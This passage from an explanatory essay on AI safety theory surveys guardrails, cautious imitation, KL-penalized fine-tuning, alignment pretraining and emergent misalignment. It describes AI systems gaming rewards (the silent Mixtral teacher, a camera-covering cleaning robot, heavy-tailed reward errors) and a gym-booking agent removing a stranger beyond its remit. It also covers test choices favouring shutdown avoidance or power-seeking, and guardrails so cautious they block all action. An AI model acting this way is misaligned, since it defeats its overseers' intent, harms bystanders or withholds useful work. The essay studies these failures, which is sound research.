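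The prior over the demonstrator's behavior still matters because the threshold has to be low enough to keep the true policy. If the true policy has a small prior weight, the threshold must be very low, which also keeps more false policies. The remaining policies then disagree more often, so the imitator asks more questions. The bound on accidents also becomes looser, because each question adds a factor to the product.

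The imitator is also only as safe as the demonstrator it copies. If the demonstrator would cause a disaster one time in ten, nothing in the calculation prevents the imitator from doing the same.

### A limit on the risk of each action

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail to check actions that another system proposes. The guardrail estimates an upper limit on the chance that an action will cause harm, and rejects the action if this limit is too high. Developers don't have to write down a definition of harm, but they need data that carry information about it. If they give the AI a written rule, it can treat different readings of the rule as different hypotheses to avoid committing to a wrong one.

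The guardrail uses a set of plausible theories. A theory belongs to this set if it has at least a share α of the combined posterior weight of itself and all the theories more probable than it. In the threshold example, the truth's share is 1/11. The theorem says that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the truth)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest forecast in the set. This holds at every time and for every action the guardrail considers. It doesn't require independent observations, so the actions can change which data come next.

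If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. If that prior weight is ten times smaller, α must be ten times smaller too, and the set may include many more false theories. Any theory in the set can block an action. The set is always finite, but with an α of 0.00005 it could hold about 92,000 theories if the most probable one had 1% of the posterior.

The paper also proves a weaker bound that doesn't need a plausible set. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted chance of harm, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the truth's prior weight. In the threshold example, this gives (0.6/11) / 0.00005, or about 1,091, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

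If observations are independent draws from one fixed source, a simpler method eventually works without a threshold. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm, then uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product. In the threshold example, the true theory scores 1 × 60 = 60 and the rival scores 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the guardrail uses the correct forecast of 60%. But if the rival predicted a 10% chance of harm, it would score 100, and the guardrail would underestimate the risk. The theorem rules out such errors after enough data, provided all theories make different predictions about the data, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

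### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these guardrails on a bandit problem with ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists, so the true list has a prior probability of about 0.001. If a reward is too high, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This imitates cases where something the user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

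With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, even when it was set to accept a fairly high risk, because its worst-case forecasts tended to be too high. The agent then rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values of α, the agent did about as well as it did with a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, though it sometimes earned less and died more often.

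The theorem guarantees very little for these middle values. For a given α, the guardrail's limit will hold with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. This is about 90% at an α of 0.0001, but above roughly 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. For larger values of α, the limit held much more often in practice than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

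So the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't give a strong reason to prefer the worst case to an ordinary average. It also used a correct prior, since the researchers drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 possibilities. In a real application, the prior might give the true theory much less weight, or none. If it gave none, the data would favor whichever theories predicted the observations best, and these could still be wrong about harm.

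### A predictor without a goal

A guardrail would be dangerous if the system behind it preferred some outcomes and distorted its estimates to bring them about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Scientist AI that is meant to avoid this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit that Bengio founded. Their proposal centers on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

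This predictor estimates harm, among other things. It isn't intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, because it isn't trying to do what anyone wants. A person or another program has to supply the goal and propose actions.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. The system then compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

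Lu and Bengio also describe a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately told it to reverse this, but it couldn't. A guardrail could have prevented the removal only if its definition of harm included a stranger losing their place.

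The predictor's prior, P₀, covers causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact depends on others. Every causal model gets some weight, and shorter ones may get more. At least one of the models must be correct. Updating P₀ on a fixed collection of n records gives the posterior, Pₙ.

The records keep claims separate from facts. If a company says its product is safe, the record shows that the company said so but leaves open whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the predictor from merely repeating what people say or adopting their goals.

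Training pushes the predictor towards Pₙ, because the training objective reaches its minimum only when the two give the same answers. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the odds of harm with and without its release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise those odds too much.

### The 2026 theorem

A real predictor will match Pₙ only approximately, so the theorem asks whether training could produce a dangerous one along the way. It calls a predictor dangerous if running it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never releasing any answers. At any point in training,

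P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their distance from Pₙ, as measured by the training objective. Before training, the network's random starting settings make some predictors more likely than others. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under these starting probabilities. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction of a band.

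Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training increases this fraction by a factor of at most 1,000. Then after training, at most one in a million is dangerous in any band, so the overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor has the same bound. The proof requires only this arithmetic, and the difficult part is showing that the initial fraction and the factor are both small.

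This bound depends on the distribution of predictors before training, not on the prior weight of the truth. That distribution acts like a second prior, over predictors rather than over worlds.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If the misjudgments were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

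They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. The figure could be far too optimistic. If a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, caused all 10,000 misjudgments, the chance would be 1%. Neural networks learn general rules that they apply to many cases, so shared causes seem much more likely than 10,000 separate ones.

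They expect C_bad to be small because training doesn't reward causing harm. Any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental link between harm and something that training does reward, such as accuracy. This is a reasonable argument against a predictor learning to scheme by being rewarded for it, but it doesn't rule out accidental links. Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors within a band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

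### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by the probabilities in Pₙ, not by what would happen in the real world. Suppose Pₙ assigns a 0.01% probability to a new drug killing patients, but the true probability is 20%. A predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly would recommend the drug and could still count as safe.

This choice makes the theorem possible. Pₙ is both the training target and the standard the theorem uses to evaluate the result, so Bengio and colleagues don't have to show that the predictor generalizes correctly from its data to the real world. More computation can bring the predictor closer to Pₙ, but it won't help if the records don't contain enough information about the drug, or if P₀ gives the correct account of it too little weight.

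A hostile hypothesis could cause the same problem if it dominated Pₙ and predicted that a harmful action was harmless. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people would discover this when they queried it for an explanation of the data. They add that such a posterior would also predict harm, which would make the guardrail stricter. This second reply works only if the hypothesis correctly predicts the harm.

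They also make an assumption about Pₙ itself, which is that even with a perfect predictor, the released answers together don't raise the odds of harm too much. The guardrail can't ensure this alone because it checks answers one at a time. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, together they could multiply them by about 21,000. Developers would have to check this condition for each harm and each way of using the system, for example by dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

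The paper also formally defines neutrality, to capture the idea that training doesn't favor some future outcomes over others. When possible futures are swapped in a way that leaves the past and the probabilities in P₀ unchanged, a neutral predictor must give the same answer to a question and its swapped version.

Suppose an object can drift left or right, and releasing a prediction affects which way it goes. If P₀ treats left and right alike, swapping them leaves P₀ unchanged, so a neutral predictor can't steer the object towards a fixed point on the right. The predictor could still steer it towards the middle, because the swap leaves the middle in place. If P₀ gives right a 60% chance, the swap changes P₀, so the definition doesn't use that swap and allows the predictor to treat the two sides differently.

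This is why Bengio and colleagues say the definition gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". They also prove that Pₙ satisfies the definition under any prior. Someone could therefore build a prior that favored a harmful outcome, and the resulting Pₙ would still count as neutral. They assume that nobody has designed the prior or chosen the data to favor such an outcome.

They leave out several other problems:

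- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, unless the errors are coordinated
- people who misuse a predictor that works as intended
- questions designed to trick the predictor
- the safety of agents that use the predictor, and of several predictors that interact
- how to choose the harm that the guardrail should prevent

They also don't provide an algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training records. The comparison with withholding an answer assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which is wrong when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

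### The price of caution

To choose a safe threshold, designers need to know how small the prior weight of the truth might be, which nobody knows for the real world. Suppose they use a prior that favors short programs, and the shortest true program is 600 bits long, so its weight is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. To have a 95% chance of keeping that program, the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would need a threshold of about 10⁻¹⁸².

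Even a very small threshold can be practical, because the weight of a false hypothesis relative to the truth can shrink exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose a false hypothesis starts with the same weight as the truth, and each observation is four times as likely under the truth. With a threshold of 1/20, the AI can discard the false hypothesis after three observations. With a threshold of 0.00005 it needs eight, and with 10⁻¹⁸² it needs about 300. An AI that can watch people for years could easily collect 300 observations.

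The most troublesome rivals to the true hypothesis are those that observation cannot refute. For any action that nobody has tried, one hypothesis says that the world is normal until someone does it, and then everyone dies. If this hypothesis takes 50 bits more to describe than the truth, it has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the truth's weight. That is far above a threshold of 10⁻¹⁸², so the guardrail blocks the action. Even after someone has tried the action safely, a new hypothesis can predict that it will be deadly on a day of the week when nobody has tried it. The pessimistic hypotheses that protect people in Cohen and Hutter's theorem can therefore also stop an AI from acting at all. So can a prior spread over very different values, as in Wei Dai's example of the negative utilitarian.

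Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. The AI can then ask the mentor instead of giving up. Cohen and Hutter prove that these questions eventually become rare, but they give no limit on how many the AI might need to ask before then. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which an extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

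The mentor must be able to do what people want from the AI, or at least show that each new kind of step is safe. That seems feasible for an AI that drives a car or answers customers' letters. If people want an AI to design a reactor that no human could, the mentor can't demonstrate the result. The AI would have to build the design from steps that people have already shown to be safe, or the AI's developers would have to raise the threshold and accept a greater risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

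## The priors that trained language models have in practice

The guardrails and imitators in the previous section start from a prior that their designers define, but nobody writes down a prior over human wishes for a language model. Developers choose an architecture, set its parameters to random values, and adjust them until the model predicts a huge amount of text well. After this pretraining, they fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples or with rewards that reflect people's judgments.

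A language model's architecture and training method make it more likely to learn some functions than others, even when those functions fit the training text equally well. This inductive bias acts as a prior during pretraining. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text, and these probabilities act as a prior for fine-tuning. They depend heavily on what people have written. If most stories about AI end in rebellion, the model may assign a high probability to text in which an AI rebels.

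### How closely training resembles Bayesian inference

Suppose you set a network's parameters at random many times and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Among those, the share that compute a particular function f is the Bayesian posterior for f:

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the chance that random parameters produce f, and P(S) is the chance that they produce any function that fits the training set S. Real training instead starts with one random network and improves it in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so it could favor quite different functions.

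Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often SGD finds each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. To measure the first, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting points, stopped each copy once it made no errors on the training data, and recorded how it labeled a test set. They estimated the posterior separately, with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. On tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and film reviews, the two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data perfectly varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both SGD and the posterior strongly favored simple functions that made few errors on the test set.

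Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from how an architecture maps parameters to functions, and that SGD has smaller effects. For example, if 990 of every 1,000 parameter settings that fit the data compute the same simple function, almost any reasonable search will find that function.

Their tasks had only two possible labels and no noise. A language model chooses among many thousands of words and word fragments and never predicts its training text perfectly, so the agreement may not carry over to language models. The theory also requires special conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise in its steps had the right strength, was equal in all directions and stayed the same throughout training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate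 Bayesian Inference* (2017) gets an approximate sampler by keeping the step size constant, so the parameters keep moving near an optimum. Ordinary training instead settles on one set of parameters, which *MCMC* (2025) calls a point estimate.

A Bayesian learner averages over its hypotheses, while training produces one network, and this difference matters for safety. If 1% of the posterior is on a hostile function, that function has 1% of the weight in each of the Bayesian learner's predictions. A training run that samples from the same posterior has a 1% chance of producing the hostile function, which then makes every prediction. The cautious methods in the previous section would compare the network with others that fit the data, but developers have no list of those networks.

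### One case where Bayes' rule is exact

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce texts that get a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text x, π(x) the probability under the new model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

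J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts from the new model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A model that switches completely to texts with a total probability of p under π₀ has a divergence of at least log(1/p), which is about 14 nats if p is one in a million.

Without the KL penalty, the model that scored best in training would give all its probability to the highest-reward text. It would be useless for most purposes, because it would always produce the same output, such as one excellent poem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

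To find the best model with the penalty, write both terms as one average:

J(π) = −β × E_π[log(π(x) / (π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)))]

The expression π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all texts, Z, gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the unique best model.

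The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. If r(x) were the logarithm of the probability that a person finds x acceptable, and β were 1, π* would be the pretrained model's distribution conditioned on the text being acceptable. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole sequence of states and actions.

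Suppose the pretrained model puts nearly all of its probability on ordinary outputs, which have a reward of 0. It gives one bad output a probability of one in a million. That output also deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 20.

| β | Factor by which the error raises the bad output's weight | Its probability relative to ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 485 million | about 485 times as likely |
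| 2 | about 22,000 | about 2% as likely |
| 4 | about 148 | about 0.015% as likely |

At β = 1, the best model produces the bad output 99.8% of the time. A better prior could prevent this as well as a stronger penalty could. If the pretrained model assigned the bad output a probability of one in a trillion, that output would be about 0.05% as likely as ordinary ones, even at β = 1. If the pretrained model assigned it zero probability, no finite reward could make the best model produce it.

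Real training only approximates the ideal result that the formula describes. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the pretrained one. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian view doesn't explain every regularity in experiments and gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β.

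### The case for staying close to human text

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues against moving a model as far from internet text as maximizing the reward would take it, even though that text contains insults, falsehoods and prejudice. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, because human preferences are hard to specify and a capable system may find an unexpected way to get a high reward. Korbak also thinks human text contains a lot of information about what people want, much of which they never state. An agent that stays close to this text may act in ways people can understand, reason with human concepts, and avoid actions that would be unthinkable to a person.

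For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward for each hour its camera sees no dirt. Covering the camera would earn the full reward, but people rarely describe that as a way to clean a house. A model of human text would give the plan a low probability, so the penalty for adopting it would be large. The penalty protects less against things that people often do or write about, such as flattery and fraud.

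### Errors that are rare and enormous

In the 20-point example, a stronger penalty was enough to make the bad output rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that strengthening the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the pretrained model has a 1/t² chance of producing a text overrated by more than t points. A new model that produces texts overrated by 1,000 points 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, and its divergence from the pretrained model is only about 0.08 nats. If the texts were overrated by a million points, the new model would need to produce them only once in 100,000 attempts to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence would be about 0.00015 nats. So a model can gain any amount of false reward, with no benefit to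 its users, while staying arbitrarily close to the pretrained model.

This trick doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error larger than t were e^(−t), a gain of 10 points from such rare texts would require about 10 nats, no matter how large the errors were. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best model's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a text's true value, and that value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit.

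They tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice. For instance, whatever makes an answer persuasive may affect both its value and the error. The heavy-tail theorem also shows only that bad models exist close to the pretrained one, and training might not find them. A reward with an upper limit would rule out this particular failure.

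### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Even with a harmless tail, the penalty is only as good as the model it measures divergence from. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has to stay close to a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. Suppose those people never take some action, but the imitation can't rule it out and takes it one time in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitation exactly then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

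Their main theorem concerns situations that have never happened before. For any program that describes how the trusted people behave, a slightly longer program describes people who behave identically until some new event, such as the first email to a particular office, and then do whatever gets the most reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight under a prior that favors short programs. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it changes that ratio.

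Once the event happens, the imitation assigns the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent can then follow that plan for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about 14 nats. Cohen and Hutter used a similar hypothesis, that the world is normal until something new happens, to protect people. Here, such a hypothesis lets the agent seek reward with little penalty. More training data helps only by including more of the simplest events, so that they are no longer new, and the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

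Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies got a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the nats the agent used were at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards the same behavior. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent about 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent about 85%.

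A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to switch completely to behavior that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student as the agent did. If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from real people's than from Mixtral's imitation of them. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can amplify simple behavior that an imitation hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show that the most rewarding plans are generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

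They suggest replacing the ordinary imitation with the cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. If the demonstrator's policy is among the plausible ones, an agent can't be further from the demonstrator than from the cautious imitation. But nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently with a large neural network, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

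### Changing what the model expects

Developers could also improve the pretrained model itself. In his thesis, Korbak added human preferences to pretraining by marking each piece of text as good or bad and then asking the trained model for good text. His models were small, and a program rated the text in place of human judges. On a test for leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, a model trained with these marks throughout scored 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 when the marks appeared only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. After ten rounds of adversarial prompts, the model trained with marks throughout was as leaky as a fine-tuned model was after one round.

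Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in difficult situations. In one version's documents the AI systems chose the harmful action, and in the other's they chose the safe one.

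They then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question had a safe option and a harmful one that would help an AI keep its goals, gain power or avoid shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not in the textbook-based ones.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
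| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on textbook questions suggests that the models learned more than the answers in the documents. Adding good examples also helped more than removing bad ones. When both models had the same fine-tuning and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra text about aligned AI chose the harmful option 9% of the time on article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The extra text lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

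Some of the results don't fit a simple Bayesian picture. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI was the worst before fine-tuning, but afterward it made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. If fine-tuning had multiplied the odds of a harmful choice by the same factor for every model, the worst model would have stayed the worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behavior more easily if the model has seen plenty of it. The order of the data also mattered, although a Bayesian learner would usually reach the same posterior in any order. Text about aligned AI had the largest effect on the pretrained models when it came near the end of training.

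The four models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on, so the results are good evidence that such text affects the models' choices. They are weaker evidence about what an AI would do over a long task. The questions offered two options and took one step to answer, the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The fine-tuning also left out the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning and agents.

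### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally undo good behavior. Researchers have found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can give harmful answers to unrelated questions about power and society, which they call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that produced it in several model families by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even a very small adjustment to a model's parameters was enough to produce it.

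*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the misaligned rate only to between 20% and 25%.

A simple example shows how a prior could cause this. Suppose a pretrained model has a prior over three kinds of adviser it could imitate, with 98% on one who is careful, 1.9% on one who is reckless about everything and 0.1% on one who is reckless only about money. Thousands of examples of reckless financial advice rule out the careful adviser. The other two predict the examples equally well, so their odds stay at 19 to 1. The model therefore gives 95% probability to the adviser who is reckless about everything,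 though its developers may have wanted it to imitate the one who is reckless only about money.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the starting model matters. Its internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without making the model broadly misaligned, but didn't find a strong one. Other researchers have had some success by adding a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside the narrow task, which gives the training process more information about what to preserve.

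Tice and colleagues found that their extra text about aligned AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In the example with the advisers, making the careful one more likely wouldn't help, because the fine-tuning data rule that adviser out. The developers would have to change the relative odds of the other two. This might explain the result, though nobody has shown that real models work this way.

### What tests can establish

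When a model does something nobody asked for, the cause could be its pretraining text, an error in the reward, a weak penalty or some combination of these. We can't tell which from the behavior alone.

A single bad result can prove that a model is capable of a failure, and a controlled experiment like that of Tice and colleagues can identify one of the causes. Good results can only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a model passed all 4,174 of their questions, and the questions were independent samples from some larger collection, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on that collection was below about 0.07%. An agent that failed at that rate would still fail about 700 times in a million actions, and a single failure that led into a trap could cause irreversible harm.

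The limit of 0.07% also applies only to questions of the same kind. It wouldn't cover a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test, or the new events in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which by definition aren't in the data. A theorem could cover untested situations, but only by assuming something about them.

### Learning the prior from people

Christiano thinks developers should change the inductive bias itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the argument from his essay "Better priors as a safety problem". Suppose people train a network to answer questions, including some whose answers they can't check. The network could learn to report the truth, or to say whatever would look best to the checkers. Both rules get the same score on the training questions if the checkers are reliable there. If the second rule is simpler for the network to represent, training may well find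 that one.

Christiano also worried that the simplest good predictor could be a hostile hypothesis. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice.

His proposed remedy, "Learning the prior", has people supply the prior. They look for a set of notes Z, written so that a person can use it, that maximizes

P_H(Z) × P_H(y₁ | x₁, Z) × P_H(y₂ | x₂, Z) × …

P_H(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. Each later factor is how probable a person who accepts the notes would find the correct label y for an example x.

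For example, suppose every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing in snow, and the system has to label photographs taken in summer. One set of notes says huskies have pointed ears and thick coats, and another says any dog standing in snow is a husky. Both fit the labeled photographs equally well. A network might rely on the snow because it is easier to detect, but if a person finds the first set of notes 100 times as plausible as the second, the first set gets 100 times the score.

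People then use the winning notes to label a random sample of the summer photographs, and a network learns from those labels to label the rest as people would. The network only has to generalize from some summer photographs to others like them. The step from winter to summer depends on the notes and on human judgment. Networks would also imitate people's estimates of the two kinds of probability in the formula, since nobody could score every possible set of notes against all the data.

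The notes have to hold everything useful that an ordinary network would learn from the data. A few pages might be enough for huskies, but a system that had to match a leading language model might need a library. Christiano suggested that another model could represent this library and answer questions about it, or debate what it implies. A person would then see only small parts of it at a time. That may be enough to label one photograph, but judging how plausible the whole library is from a few fragments is much harder.

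Christiano and others came to doubt that the notes could be separate from the network. About a year after his proposal, he wrote that the notes would have to reflect the structure of the network people were trying to avoid. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, wrote in April 2022 that the notes would probably end up as a network's parameters. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said on the AXRP podcast that she and her colleagues had no ideas that seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right.

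If the notes are a network's parameters, people can't use them without working out what the parameters mean. Barnes compared the proposal with "microscope AI", in which researchers train an ordinary network and then extract what it has learned in a form people can understand. Learning the prior would search for that understandable form directly, but both approaches need a way to write down what a large network has learned so that a person can read it.

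## Does a well-chosen prior make intent alignment workable?

If people could write down a prior they trusted, in Christiano's notes or in some other form, would an AI that tries to do what its operator wants be safe enough to use? Kosoy and Shah argued about this in the comments on Christiano's definition. They agreed that a great deal depends on the prior, but disagreed about what that means for intent alignment.

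### What a good prior leaves for good motives to do

The argument began with Beta, the agent who tricks an AI into believing it is in a simulation. Kosoy's regret bounds hold against Beta only because her prior excludes worlds in which waiting for the user's answer is disastrous. Shah pointed out that developers could build the same exclusion into an intent-aligned AI. Kosoy accepted that intent alignment works with the right prior, but said that in that case "the assumptions about the prior are doing all the work" and intent alignment is not sufficient by itself.

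She supports this with the AI whose hypotheses contain a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user, H, truly wants. Suppose the AI's prior assigns 90% to the hypothesis that the true reward is the number of paperclips, and 10% to the hypothesis that it is the amount of fruit in H's kitchen. If nothing in the prior links the true reward to H's behavior, H is equally likely to object to paperclips under both hypotheses. H's objections therefore leave the odds at 9 to 1, and the AI keeps making paperclips however often H begs it to stop. Christiano's typical misaligned AI wants paperclips, but this one could be called intent-aligned, because it is maximizing what it believes H truly wants.

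If we also assume that H objects to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, each objection to making paperclips divides the odds on the paperclip hypothesis by nine. After one objection the odds are even, and after two they are 9 to 1 in favor of fruit. The new assumption makes the AI useful without changing its goal.

Shah could reply by applying the test he had suggested, which is to ask what a system would do in other situations. The first AI would act the same way whatever H wanted, so it isn't trying to do what H wants. This reply would preserve the concept of intent alignment, but Shah would be conceding Kosoy's main point, because applying the test requires examining the prior.

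But Kosoy goes too far when she says success depends entirely on the prior. An AI whose goal was power could use an excellent model of H to persuade H to hand over power, just as a con artist can exploit a perfect understanding of a victim's wishes. Her example excludes this possibility because it gives the AI the right goal by definition, so only the prior can go wrong.

Shah also replied that regret bounds have the same weakness. He said that both regret bounds and assistance games "pass the buck" to a well-specified set of hypotheses about rewards, beliefs and observations. He admitted that intent alignment does something similar, because someone still has to define "trying" or "corrigibility".

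Kosoy answered that a proof only has to show that the stated assumptions are sufficient, and that finding out whether those assumptions are true is a task for other sciences.

Shah is right that a theorem doesn't reduce dependence on the prior. The agent that sat still for fear of losing all reward had the lowest possible expected regret under its prior but still did badly. A theorem does identify what people need to check, as Kosoy argues. Her delegative theorem requires an adviser who never enters a trap, so a hospital could at least ask whether its surgeons meet that condition. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions under which "trying to do what H wants" is enough. But some of Kosoy's assumptions are hard to check, such as that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately.

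*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a different doubt, about AIs that use reinforcement learning to choose their thoughts as well as their actions. Kosoy hopes that a regret bound will rule out strange failures indirectly. The essay argues that, for this kind of AI, researchers would have to rule out those failures directly before they could prove a bound. If so, the bound would not help researchers find them.

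### Two machines and a bridge

Shah also thought developers should work on intent alignment first. He imagined Kosoy objecting that intent alignment might reduce a risk from 10% to 3%, while her program might reduce it to 1%. He replied that people could first reduce it to 3% and then work on the rest. This order makes sense only if developers can achieve intent alignment before they have a good prior, which the paperclip example makes doubtful.

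His example of two machines that count coin tosses supports the same strategy. The error-prone machine A was right about 97% of the time, while a bet on the perfect machine B gave only 75%.

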